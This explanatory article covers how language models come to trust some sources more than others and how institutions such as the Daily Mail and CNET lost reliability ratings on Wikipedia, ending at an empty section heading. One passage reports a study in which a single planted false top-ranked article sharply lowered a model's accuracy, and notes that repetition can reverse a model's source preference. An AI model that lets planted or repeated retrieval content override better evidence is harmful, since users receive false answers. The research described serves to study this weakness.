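# Revising how much AI systems trust a source when the institution behind it declines

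## How trust in sources enters a language model, and how institutions lose reliability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on very large amounts of existing text, including newspapers, encyclopedias, government websites, scientific journals and ordinary web pages. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer a question. These sources are not equally reliable, so developers build systems that favour some text over other text. Developers sometimes name the sources they prefer, but more often they favour them indirectly. Authority weight is how strongly a training or search system favours text because of where it comes from.

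A source's reliability is how often its factual claims are right and how it corrects its errors. Reliability can change when a newspaper lays off its copy editors, a ministry takes over a public broadcaster, or an agency alters its old records. Degradation means a lasting fall in a source's accuracy or checking. A change in political views is different, because a source can change its views without becoming less accurate. A language model can keep giving a degraded source the authority it earned in its good years, even after the practices that earned it have ended.

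### Where authority weight enters

A language model first learns from a large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most of this text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail how the developers cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by removing junk and duplicates.

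The crudest way to filter training data is with a blocklist, a list of web addresses whose pages developers discard. Blocklists were used for Olmo 3 and for *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl. Both lists target spam and adult sites rather than inaccurate reporting. Publishers also keep their own pages out with robots.txt, a file that states which crawlers may visit a site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Crawlers can ignore the file, so its effect on any particular corpus is uncertain, but it could shift the balance of sources even if no one decides to rate them differently.

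Developers then apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter the corpus. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no clear definition in this field. A classifier learns from examples, so what counts as quality depends on the examples. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on an early Google model, describes a classifier that learned to tell Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites from other pages. Olmo 3's developers instead used mostly chatbot conversations and question-and-answer text as their good examples. According to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), another common filter, FineWeb-Edu, imitates a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. None of these classifiers checks whether a page is true, so a newspaper that stopped checking its facts but kept printing fluent, well-organised articles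 would probably score much as before.

The data mixture determines how much of each kind of text a model is trained on, and developers have often given particular named sources extra weight. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained two or three times on most of the datasets its developers considered higher quality, but on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. In GLaM, Wikipedia had about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and made up 6% of the training mixture, while filtered web pages had 143 billion tokens and made up 42%. A given passage of Wikipedia was therefore used about seven times as often as a given passage from the web.

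*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes curation as starting with extra weight for Wikipedia, books and other known sources, but practice varies. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that adding such sources helped when the web text was poorly filtered and hurt on average when it was filtered well. In Olmo 3, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the mixture, while the web pages with the highest quality scores can appear up to seven times. Much of the weight has moved from named sources to pages that a quality classifier scores highly. A practical reason is the number of websites. In a sample of Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 websites with more than a thousand documents each, which people could perhaps rate by hand, and 14.7 million with fewer, which they could not.

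Old judgements also carry over into new models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) relied on the quality filtering of four earlier public datasets instead of filtering again. Olmo 3's training data includes web pages up to the end of 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, often on judgements of its answers by people or other models, and this can change which sources it favours. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models, including two that started from the same pretrained model but had different later training. Those two had markedly different source preferences. Human judges may also trust some sources too readily. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), non-expert annotators marked about 95% of mainstream news media as trustworthy, which the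 researchers considered too generous and suspected was due to popularity.

The resulting preferences can influence a model's choices more than the text it is given. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to pick one. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but kept the articles the same, the models' choices shifted noticeably. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased the skew.

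Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, ran a similar test on models that read images. They put the names of eight outlets on the same six articles and asked the models whether each page came from a credible news source. In the model they studied most closely, the odds of a "yes" ranged from about 550 to 1 in favour for *The New York Times* to about 100 to 1 against for the *National Enquirer*. This ordering matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88, though eight outlets is a small sample. These preferences are therefore mostly warranted, but with specific errors, such as rating the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, too highly.

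A source doesn't need a familiar name for a language model to favor it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users, and had them contradict each other. Across 13 models, the overall ranking was government first, newspapers next and individuals last. Some of a source's authority evidently comes from the type of institution it is, and a government agency that became less reliable would presumably keep that part.

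The last point at which trust in sources enters is retrieval, when a system fetches documents for the model to use in answering a question. A search system ranks the documents, and a high rank works like a recommendation. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial webs and placed one plausible but false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could still search for and read true articles without limit. All six models tested are older than today's leading systems, so the size of the drop may not carry over. Schuster and colleagues found that merely repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one.

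### How institutions degrade

Institutions lose reliability in several ways, and these often overlap:

- Slow loss of checking: the name and format stay the same while the people who verified the work leave.
- Change of owner: a buyer with other priorities cuts or redirects the editorial work.
- Political control: officials gain power over what the institution publishes.
- Tampering with records: someone alters or removes published material without disclosing it.
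- Decline on one subject: the institution remains sound in general but not on a particular topic, as critics of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention argue about its vaccine page.

A change of ownership often comes with less checking. Peterson and Dunaway (2023) tracked 211 major US newspapers from 2005 to 2022. They estimated that purchase by an investment owner, such as a hedge fund or private equity firm, reduced a newsroom by nine reporters and editors, or about 14% of the average staff. *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* also reports fewer journalists and a shift away from news about local government, but finds that newspapers under these owners were less likely to close. Some towns may otherwise have had no paper at all. Staff cuts also don't show whether a newspaper makes more errors, so a developer who reduced its weight on the day of its sale would be acting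 on a risk factor, before any record of mistakes existed.

*Growing threats to media pluralism and the independence of the media* (Grippo, 2026), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, uses "media capture" to mean editorial control by political and economic actors. A party with a stake in the result can also capture the process that rates sources. State Media Monitor (2025), a yearly survey of state and public media, classed 512 of 606 outlets as captured or controlled. But Polish public television and radio moved up in its classification after a change of government, and South Korea's public broadcaster KBS regained its independent status after reforms to broadcasting law. A system that only lowers its trust in sources would miss these recoveries.

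Tampering with records is harder to notice because the source can look exactly as it did before. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) examined US health datasets that agencies had edited in early 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the agencies had substantially altered about half of 232 datasets and acknowledged changes in only 15. In 106 of the datasets, the edit replaced the word "gender" with "sex".

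### Accuracy, bias and agreement

People who disagree about a source tend to confuse whether its factual claims are right, whether it leans to one side, and whether the people rating it agree with it. A partisan magazine can get its facts right while printing only the facts that suit it, and an outlet with no discernible politics can be careless. State Media Monitor grades outlets by who controls them, so its grades don't show how often an outlet is wrong.

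The health datasets show why the separation is useful. People disagree politically about which word an agency should use on a new survey. But if respondents answered a question about gender, relabeling the column "sex" misdescribes their answers, whichever word one prefers. Failing to log the change is also a fault in how the agency handles corrections.

Psychologists have found that bias and competence affect persuasion differently. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* treats them as separate traits of a political source. In its two studies, people found a source more persuasive when the claim went against the source's own leaning. This is sensible, because a party newspaper that reports its own party's scandal has overcome a motive to stay silent.

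Agreement is the easiest of the three to mistake for accuracy. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which people rated a source as more reliable after it made claims they already expected. This is partly reasonable, since a stranger who gets known facts right deserves some trust, but it can mislead people whose expectations are wrong. *Knowledge through social networks* reports simulations in which judging sources by their fit with expectations improved accuracy in some settings but also split groups of initially identical agents into opposing camps. A language model that judged sources by their fit with its training data would be using much the same strategy, with expectations that came from the old corpus.

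A lower rating can also reflect a change in the rater rather than the source. State Media Monitor (2024) reported a 1% increase in outlets without editorial independence in a year when it had added 13 countries to the survey, so part of the increase may reflect wider coverage. Automated raters have the same weakness. The two models that Khan and colleagues compared had different preferences among the same outlets because they were trained differently. Having the new rater also grade the source's older articles is a useful check. If those articles score lower than they used to, the rater's standard has probably changed.

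### Two errors

Anyone who revises authority weights can do harm by trusting a declined source for too long or by downgrading a sound one on thin evidence. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to show that even otherwise ideal reasoners do worse when they misjudge the quality of their evidence.

Reducing wrongful downgrades tends to increase missed declines, and vice versa. Suppose a sound source gets 95% of its factual claims right, and a rater checks 20 claims at random and downgrades any source with two or more errors. The rater will wrongly downgrade the sound source about 26% of the time. If another source has fallen to 85%, the same rule will miss the decline about 18% of the time. Waiting for a third error cuts wrongful downgrades to about 8% but raises missed declines to about 40%. Improving both figures requires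 checking more claims, which costs money.

The disappearance of a page from a government website can look alarming, but it is thin evidence because it doesn't show whether the removal was political. In 2017 the US National Park Service took the climate action plans of 92 national parks off its website, which alarmed scientists and campaign groups. The agency later restored the plans after updating them to meet accessibility rules, according to *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*. The same study describes other removals and rewordings from those years that did serve political ends, so there was some reason to suspect a political motive.

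Whoever buys a newspaper or takes over an agency also acquires the authority weight a model gives its name, so leaving the old weights in place isn't neutral, even if it may seem cautious. A higher weight also gives people more reason to capture the institution. Khan and colleagues warn of models amplifying "reputational inertia" in this way.

A system that follows the latest controversy has a different bias. The 20 claims in the example were a random sample, whereas a public controversy usually begins because someone went looking for errors. Critics look hardest at large outlets and at outlets they dislike, so a system that responds to scandal gives power to whoever can organise one. It also overlooks obscure sources that nobody checks. Judging sources by how their claims turned out, one of the strategies that Hahn and colleagues compare, is less prone to this bias. But it can take a long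 time to learn how a claim turned out, and people may not agree about it on the most contested subjects.

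## The Daily Mail and Wikipedia's procedure for deprecating a source

Volunteer editors write Wikipedia, and its rules require them to rely on published sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. On 8 February 2017, editors of the English-language edition decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid with one of the world's most visited news websites, did not have that reputation. The *Mail* became the first source with the status now called deprecation, which bars editors from citing it except in narrow circumstances. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page calls the decision a landmark, and editors who want to deprecate other sources usually reuse the decision's wording.

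### The 2017 decision

Wikipedia editors had argued about the *Mail* since at least early 2015, often on the discussion pages of individual articles. In January 2017 the editor Hillbillyholiday opened a request for comment (RfC) about it. An RfC is a formal, archived discussion that any editor can join and that experienced editors, called closers, summarise at the end. According to *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail* (Mayhew, 2017), the question was whether to prohibit the paper as a source. Hillbillyholiday wanted a restriction just short of blacklisting, under which editors could cite the *Mail* only after showing a need to use it instead of another source.

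Supporters of deprecating the *Mail* accused it of poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication, and linked to stories they considered false. One editor, quoted in The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, said it had invented quotations and doctored pictures. This editor would not trust it even for sports scores, because other papers would also report any match that really took place. Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, quotes an editor who had once defended the *Mail* on uncontroversial subjects such as sport but thought it had "got much worse". The Outline's *Wikipedia’s method for sorting out “good” and “bad” sources is a mess* cites, as an example of fabrication, a *Mail* story that reported the wrong verdict in the murder trial of Amanda Knox, an American student in Italy, and included made-up quotes and colourful description.

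Opponents replied that the *Mail* was reliable on some subjects. The closers answered that editors could cite other sources, since better ones should exist for those subjects too (BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* reproduces their answer). Opponents also argued that the paper may have been more reliable in the past, and that editors might need to cite it in articles about the *Mail* itself. The closers thought these were good points that would rarely come up, and left them to common sense. Other opponents objected to singling out one paper when editors could still cite others that were just as bad. The closers said this was outside the scope of the discussion, but that editors could propose the same treatment for those papers later.

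The decision rested largely on the closers' answer about better sources. They had to establish only that editors would lose little by citing something else, not that the *Mail* was usually wrong. That is a reasonable rule for an encyclopedia, which needs just one good source for each fact. But it means that the decision's phrase "generally unreliable" does not stand for any measured rate of error.

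Published counts of the participants differ. Mayhew gives 58 supporters out of 84 editors, and The Outline gives 77 participants with two thirds in support. The *Mail* reported 75 votes and later 53 supporters. Support was probably between two thirds and 70%. Mayhew wrote that the motion passed within 24 hours, but Nieman Lab and the *Mail* describe about a month of discussion.

Closers are supposed to decide an RfC by weighing the arguments rather than counting votes, so a minority can win with a better case. More administrators (editors with extra powers) than usual closed the *Mail* discussion. One declared the consensus and four others co-signed.

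The decision said that editors should generally not cite the newspaper or its website, "especially when other more reliable sources exist". They also could not use the *Mail* to show notability, Wikipedia's test of whether a subject deserves an article. The closers asked for an automatic warning to anyone adding a *Mail* citation and encouraged volunteers to review the existing ones. There were about 12,000 of these, according to the head of the charity Wikimedia UK. Months later, The Outline found that the warning was not active and that editors were still adding *Mail* citations. One had done so that week because he could find no other source for his subject.

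Many newspapers called this a ban. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Wikipedia and generally leaves editorial policy to volunteers, objected to the word in a statement reprinted in *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia* (TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth). Bri and Pythoncoder also considered it misleading in *Reliable Sources Noticeboard editors discuss deprecating sources* (2018), because software blocked links to only a very small number of sources; the *Mail* was not one of them.

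### The replies, and the second vote of no confidence

The *Mail* called the decision a "cynical politically motivated attempt to stifle the free press". Its spokesperson described the proposer as an obsessive newspaper-hater and complained that a tiny group had decided for a site with 30 million registered editors. That comparison is unfair because most registered accounts are inactive. The Outline reports that 135,000 people edit in a given month and that more than 2,000 users were watching the discussion. Even so, 77 people is a small group to decide how millions of readers see a national newspaper.

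The spokesperson's factual defence was that the *Mail* and its website had together published more than half a million stories in the previous year, while the press regulator IPSO had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. That is less than one upheld complaint per 125,000 stories. But a regulator rules only when someone complains and persists, and most errors never get that far, so this rate is a very poor measure of how often the paper is wrong.

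*The Times*, another British newspaper, thought the editors' strictness reflected "less a concern for accuracy than dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions". The editors' later discussions give this some support. In November 2019, one editor wrote on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 280*, 2019) that he disliked the *Mail* mainly for its bias and considered its facts generally good, because British papers want to avoid being sued. Others replied with cases of altered statements and invented celebrity quotes, which are failures of accuracy whatever one thinks of the paper's politics. Editors could dislike the paper's politics and also think it inaccurate, so their dislike doesn't show that the examples were wrong, though it is a reason to check them.

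In an exchange that Mayhew reports, the proposer, Hillbillyholiday, wrote that he had not expected the RfC to pass and had begun to regret using "Mail-style tactics" of sensationalism and misrepresenting sources. The tone was joking, but the remark is another reason to want confirmation that someone who had not helped collect the examples had checked them. Proposing a downgrade can also be unpleasant. According to TeeVeeed and colleagues, Hillbillyholiday said that *Mail* staff had visited a family member unannounced, and later said that they had come back.

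Other editors challenged the decision in a second RfC, and the community upheld it. Accounts date the second RfC to 2018 or 2019, probably because the discussion ran over the new year. An editor linked to it as a current thread on 14 January 2019, in Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 257*. By November 2019 editors had held 37 discussions about the *Mail*, and they still disagreed about what they had decided. The word "deprecate" did not appear in the 2017 summary. Editors adopted the term afterwards, and someone wrote the page explaining it while the second RfC was under way.

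Editors also disagreed about citing the *Mail* for sport. One recalled that the RfC had exempted sports coverage, although the parts of the 2017 summary that the press quoted contain no such exemption. Another saw no problem with citing the paper for transfer fees and match results, since it had no record of fabricating them. A third pointed out that results are the easiest facts to find elsewhere. The deprecation did not at first apply to *The Mail on Sunday*, a sister paper with its own editorial staff, which editors deprecated separately in November 2020.

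### How the procedure works now

An editor who doubts a source usually starts at the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page with searchable archives. Many questions, such as whether an article can support a particular claim, need only an ordinary discussion there. A proposal to deprecate a source requires a request for comment (RfC), and editors expect the source to be one that people often cite or argue about. If editors haven't already discussed the source at length, the deprecated sources page recommends an ordinary discussion first. Obvious satire, such as *The Onion*, doesn't need an RfC unless someone seriously argues that it is reliable.

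In the 2017 RfC, editors considered a single proposal, to prohibit the *Mail*. Editors now commonly choose among four options: generally reliable, unclear or subject to additional considerations, generally unreliable, and deprecated. They give reasons for their choice, which they often call a "!vote", meaning "not a vote", because "!" means "not" in many programming languages.

A closer then reads the arguments and writes a summary. Only a newer RfC can overturn that summary, unless it is clearly outdated. Weighing arguments should protect a source from a crowd that turns up without evidence, but it relies heavily on the closer's judgement. In Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/Deprecated sources* (2021), an editor described a well-attended case where the choice was between "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". The closer set aside evidence that the source was unreliable, reasoning that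 it did not help to choose between the two. The editor thought evidence of how bad the source was should have counted.

Editors record the result on Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a public table of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly disputed. The list has five main ratings, shown here with examples from May 2024.

| Rating | What it means | Can editors cite it? | Example |
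|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | A reputation for checking facts and correcting errors in its area of expertise | Usually | Agence France-Presse |
| No consensus, unclear, or additional considerations | Editors disagree, or trust it only in some circumstances | Case by case | AskMen |
| Generally unreliable | Often weak checking, uncorrected errors, or self-published or user-written material | Not normally, and never about a living person | AlterNet |
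| Deprecated | An RfC found it generally unreliable and prohibited most uses | Only under narrow exceptions | *Daily Mail* |
| Blacklisted | Persistent abuse, usually link spamming | No, software blocks the link unless editors approve an exception | City-Data |

A developer turning these ratings into numbers could not assume that a blacklisted site is less accurate than a deprecated one, because blacklisting is mainly a response to spam. A source can also have different ratings for different topics. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news agency, is rated "no consensus" for general topics but "generally unreliable" for international politics and controversial subjects.

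Without an RfC, editors generally expect two significant discussions before they list a source, but a noticeboard thread with the source's name in its heading can count as significant with only two participants. Absence from the list doesn't show whether a source is reliable, since a source may be missing because it is so obviously good that nobody ever questioned it. An AI system that gave unlisted sources a low weight would therefore penalise some of the best ones.

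Software partly enforces deprecation. For most deprecated sources, a bot removes links added by unregistered users and by accounts less than seven days old. Editors with older accounts see a warning but can still save the edit, which the software then tags so that others can find it.

Deprecation has narrow exceptions. Editors can cite a deprecated source for uncontroversial facts about itself, for its own views when it is the subject of discussion, or when they can show a need to use it instead of other sources. Some sources also have their own exceptions, such as one for older *Mail* articles, which may have been more reliable. Under the guidance on the deprecated sources page, editors should review old citations one by one and not delete them indiscriminately.

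Anyone can ask to reopen a rating if circumstances have changed, or if there is new evidence or a new argument. Editors may treat repeated attempts soon after a clear decision as disruptive. After four calendar years without a noticeboard discussion, the list marks most entries as stale, but the old rating still applies unless there is reason to think things have changed. When a source has changed, a new rating doesn't apply to what it published before the change, so the technology site CNET has different ratings for different periods.

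These rules make it hard for people to keep asking until they get the answer they want, but they also favour a source's existing rating. A deprecated newspaper that hired fact-checkers would stay deprecated until an editor collected evidence in its favour, and volunteers may have little interest in doing that for a paper they dislike.

### What counts as evidence

Wikipedia has no fixed standard of evidence for deprecation. As of May 2024, the deprecated sources page was an information page, which has less standing than a policy or guideline. Editors who want a source downgraded mostly cite false stories it has published, preferably with signs that the outlet invented something or refused to correct it. In its statement on the *Mail*, the Wikimedia Foundation also said that an outlet that publishes corrections is more likely to check its facts.

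Editors also look at what outsiders have found. In January 2019 an editor who wanted Fox News treated like the *Mail* cited PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that had rated fewer than half of the Fox statements it examined as at least mostly true. Fact-checkers tend to pick statements that sound doubtful, though, so their tallies probably overstate how often an outlet is wrong. Editors can also consider how other reliable sources treat the outlet, for example whether they repeat its reporting or say it habitually publishes falsehoods. This usefully draws on people outside Wikipedia, but it tends to favour outlets that are already respected, and reputation can lag behind a real decline.

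Some editors think the procedure is a free-for-all. The editor who drafted a 2021 request for comment, *Requests for comment/Deprecated and unreliable sources*, complained that editors had ignored IPSO's rulings when they discussed *The Mail on Sunday*, and at least one had called IPSO a captured regulator. In other cases, he said, they had relied heavily on IPSO's rulings, sometimes as the only basis for deprecation. Another editor objected that seven people had been enough to deprecate *FrontPage Magazine*, although he had no wish to cite it himself. A third suspected that "generally unreliable" often meant that the editors who took part disliked the source. On the request's talk page, the drafter described it as somewhere between a consensus discussion and brainstorming, so it settled nothing.

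More participants and a written standard would help with some of this, but critics would still find more false stories at large outlets. Suppose one in a thousand stories in the *Mail* were seriously false. At half a million stories a year, its critics would have 500 to choose from. A paper with 20,000 stories a year and ten times the error rate would give them only 200, so the *Mail* would look worse on a list of falsehoods even though it was more accurate.

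A comparison with other newspapers would correct for this, but the procedure discourages it. Editors do not accept the existence of equally bad sources as an argument against deprecation. A closer in a later RfC explained that people could use the argument in every discussion, and editors could then never deprecate any source. The rule makes sense for deciding whether to stop citing a source, but it leaves open whether the *Mail* was less accurate than *The Sun*, which editors deprecated two years later, or than papers they never discussed.

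The best defence of the Wikipedia editors' method is that a single falsehood can be evidence of how a paper works, even if its error rate is unknown. A careful newspaper editor can miss a wrong date but should not let through a whole courtroom scene that never happened. Some Wikipedia editors have said, roughly, that a "generally unreliable" source may repeat bad claims, whereas they could not trust the *Mail*, a "deprecated" one, even to reproduce a quotation accurately. On this view, the examples could justify deprecation if they were genuine, especially if the paper left them uncorrected. But a developer could not use them to work out what share of the *Mail*'s articles contain errors, which is what matters for deciding how heavily a model should rely on millions of them.

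Editors could measure that share. In the November 2019 thread, an editor surprised by an example someone had posted suggested a "fact-checking sample" of the *Mail*'s sports scores. A proper study would draw articles at random from the *Mail* and a comparison paper, and hide the paper's name from the checkers where possible. This would be a lot of work for volunteers, because if 5% of one paper's articles and 10% of the other's contained a serious error, they would need to check about 435 articles from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

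The evidence that the *Mail* declined is weaker still. One supporter thought it had become much worse, and the closers accepted that it may once have been better, but the decision gives no date for a change. The *Mail* is the standard example of a community withdrawing trust from a newspaper, but it is not a well-documented case of decline. It may have had the same faults for decades before Wikipedia's editors acted. A developer who copied Wikipedia's rating could therefore give less weight to articles from 1950 because of stories published in the 2010s.

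### What deprecation changes on Wikipedia

The downgrade appears to change what editors do. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) used the perennial sources list as of September 2021, when it covered 356 web domains. They treated 54 of these as risky, 36 deprecated and 18 blacklisted. They traced 4.2 million citations to domains on the list, recording when editors added each one and when, if ever, they removed it.

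For the risky domains, the researchers compared how long citations lasted in the year before a domain was deprecated or blacklisted and in the year after. The median lifespan of a citation fell from 146 days to 45, but the 75th percentile fell by only about two months.

Another comparison suggests that the ratings had an effect. The share of Wikipedia articles that cited at least one of the 54 risky domains fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in 2022. Over the same period, the share citing a site on a list of 791 dubious websites, compiled by the media scholar Melissa Zimdars, stayed at 0.65%. If editors had become stricter about all bad sources, both shares should have fallen. The comparison is rough, because the two lists contain different kinds of sites and editors may have chosen to rate the ones they were already removing. There was no similar comparison for how long citations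 lasted, so part of the drop in citation lifetime could have had other causes.

Baigutanova and colleagues also excluded the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* from their main result on how long citations last, because editors had repeatedly disputed the status of both newspapers. In an appendix that includes them, most of their citations fall in the long-lived group. In November 2019, almost three years after the decision, an editor likewise counted about 900 biographies of living people that still cited the *Mail*, roughly half the earlier number. Deprecation seems to work quickly on minor sources that few people defend, but slowly on a large newspaper that editors have cited thousands of times.

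None of this shows whether Wikipedia became more accurate. The researchers did not check the articles in the 54 domains, and they acknowledge that their measure does not capture whether a cited source supports the claim attached to it. An editor may replace a *Mail* link with a better one and leave the sentence unchanged, or may delete a sentence that was true. The study also takes its definition of a risky source from the editors' ratings, so the figures would have improved in the same way if editors had deprecated an accurate newspaper and removed its citations.

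## CNET, archive.today and ratings that change from a known date

The Wikipedia editors who deprecated the *Daily Mail* never said when it had declined, but those who downgraded CNET, an American technology news site, did give dates. CNET has a dated rating, which gives a source different grades for different periods. It has three grades, so an editor who wants to cite a CNET article has to check when it was published.

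### How editors dated CNET's decline

Red Ventures, a digital marketing company, bought CNET on 30 October 2020, according to EncycloReader, a site that republishes Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia editors kept rating CNET "generally reliable" for more than two years. In January 2023, the technology magazine Futurism reported that CNET had quietly published dozens of AI-generated articles, many with errors. An editor named Gerard warned other Wikipedia editors on 18 January, a few days after the first report, according to a later Futurism article that OSnews quotes.

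The discussion that followed led to the split rating. In June 2025, Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/2*, gave these grades and reasons:

| Articles published | Rating | What editors relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2020 | Generally reliable on technology | CNET's standing in many earlier discussions |
| October 2020 to October 2022 | No consensus | Executives pressed writers to favour advertisers, in news stories as well as reviews |
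| From November 2022 | Generally unreliable | An AI tool wrote more than 70 finance articles, and CNET corrected over half of them |

October 2020 is when CNET was sold to Red Ventures. The evidence about advertisers shows what happened under Red Ventures, but it doesn't show that standards fell that month, and the change was probably more gradual. Red Ventures took over on the 30th, so nearly all of that month's articles have the lower rating even though the previous owner published them. An encyclopedia editor can ignore this mistake, but a program that sorted articles by date would give all the October articles the lower rating.

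The evidence for November 2022 is firmer, because that is when CNET started using the AI tool. The articles appeared under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and editors noted that CNET had not formally disclosed its use of AI until Futurism and The Verge exposed it. TechSpot's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating* reports that CNET's leaders said they had introduced the articles "quietly" but not "in secret", and that they paused the tool. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said the site had used AI for 77 short articles, about 1% of what it had published since November. In her account, reported in The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content*, editors revised and expanded AI drafts.

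If those figures are right, CNET published about 7,700 articles in under three months, and the AI articles it had to correct made up roughly half of one percent. The rating also covers all the others and everything CNET has published since it paused the tool. That looks harsh, and editors could have limited the rating to personal finance.

But Guglielmo's account of the process arguably hurts CNET more than her numbers help it. If people edited every draft and over half of the articles still needed correcting, the editing was poor, and CNET's other articles may have been edited the same way. A Wikipedia editor quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* complained that CNET had credited some AI text to people and had claimed that people vetted all of it. Wikipedia editors also considered the problem with advertisers unresolved, and that problem was never limited to finance.

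### Rating the owner instead of the site

Red Ventures had also used AI at other sites it owned, including Bankrate and CreditCards.com. In January 2024 an editor called Chess opened a request for comment on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard about whether to rate most of the company's sites together (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 430*, 2024). The proposal covered only what each site published while Red Ventures owned it. It left out CNET and other sites that already had ratings, but included the technology site ZDNet and the travel publisher Lonely Planet.

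Chess argued that Red Ventures bought sites that ranked well in search engines and filled them with cheap AI text that earned sales commissions. By the time editors had rated one site, Chess argued, the company would have another. Chess's best evidence was that the sites shared staff. One executive oversaw financial content at CNET, Bankrate and CreditCards.com, and one editor ran AI content across the company.

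JPxG, the strongest opponent, called it "medieval" to condemn one outlet for what another with the same owner had done. He also asked whether holding 40% of the shares would count as ownership if nobody else held more. Another opponent thought the long list of exceptions showed that the category didn't work. A third, Red-tailed hawk, defended Lonely Planet's printed guidebooks, which editors use for subjects such as transport in Madagascar. *The New York Times* had run Lonely Planet guides through an AI detector and found almost no chance that AI had written them. Another editor doubted that such detectors work, but Chess accepted that the rating should cover only websites.

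Fifteen of the 22 editors who stated a preference wanted "generally unreliable" or worse, at least for the websites. The evidence of shared staff supports rating the company's finance sites together, but it is much less relevant to a guidebook with its own writers.

In other cases, editors have looked for evidence about the particular newsroom. In 2024 they rated Check Your Fact, a fact-checking site, generally reliable because its newsroom is independent, even though its owner is the deprecated Daily Caller. An editor in Wikipedia's *Archive 472* (2025) recalled that Hardcore Gamer, a video game site, similarly kept its good rating after a sale because nobody had shown that the new owner's poor practices had spread to it. Under this approach, editors start checking a site when its owner changes, but they change its rating only if they find problems.

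### What a dated rating requires

Wikipedia editors also treat *Newsweek* articles from before and after 2013 differently. IBT Media bought the magazine that year and, in the editors' view, put clickbait headlines ahead of good reporting. Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide, which helps volunteers check new articles, lists the pre-2013 issues separately among reliable sources. Editors judge later articles case by case.

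A single "generally unreliable" rating for all of CNET would discredit decades of sound technology reporting because of what a later owner did, while a single "generally reliable" rating would let that owner benefit from its predecessors' reputation. That reputation has commercial value: a former Red Ventures employee told Futurism that the downgrade could "put a huge dent in their SEO efforts", meaning the company's attempts to rank highly in search engines. A dated rating makes it less profitable to buy a trusted publication and lower its standards, but only if raters act quickly, and in CNET's case they took more than two years.

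To use a dated rating, someone has to know when the source changed, and a slow loss of staff, unlike a sale, may have no clear date. BuzzFeed News, which closed in 2023, had layoffs in January 2019. Wikipedia's perennial sources list records that some editors advise more caution with articles published after the layoffs, but editors never lowered the rating. For a gradual decline, marking a period as "uncertain", like CNET's two years of "no consensus", is more accurate than choosing a single cutoff date.

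Each page also needs a reliable publication date. Editors in the Red Ventures discussion pointed out that Wikipedia's warning software recognises deprecated sources by their web addresses, which often contain no date. The software therefore couldn't warn about a site's new articles without also warning about its old ones. An AI developer can read the whole page, but the date printed on it may be misleading. According to Chess, ZDNet republished a guide to Linux desktops every year at the same address, so a link that an editor added before the sale could lead to text written after it.

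The hardest requirement is to notice when someone has edited an old page without saying so. A rater needs an earlier copy to do this. Web archives use programs called crawlers to save pages and record when each copy was made. A copy saved in 2019 shows that its text existed by then, whatever date is on the live page now.

Archives also keep pages that publishers remove. Red Ventures began deleting thousands of old CNET articles in 2023, so archived copies may be all that remains from part of the site's most trusted period. The magazine Salon announced in November 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, has more than 250,000 Salon articles in its Wayback Machine, but it is unclear how long Salon's website will keep them, according to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026).

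### archive.today

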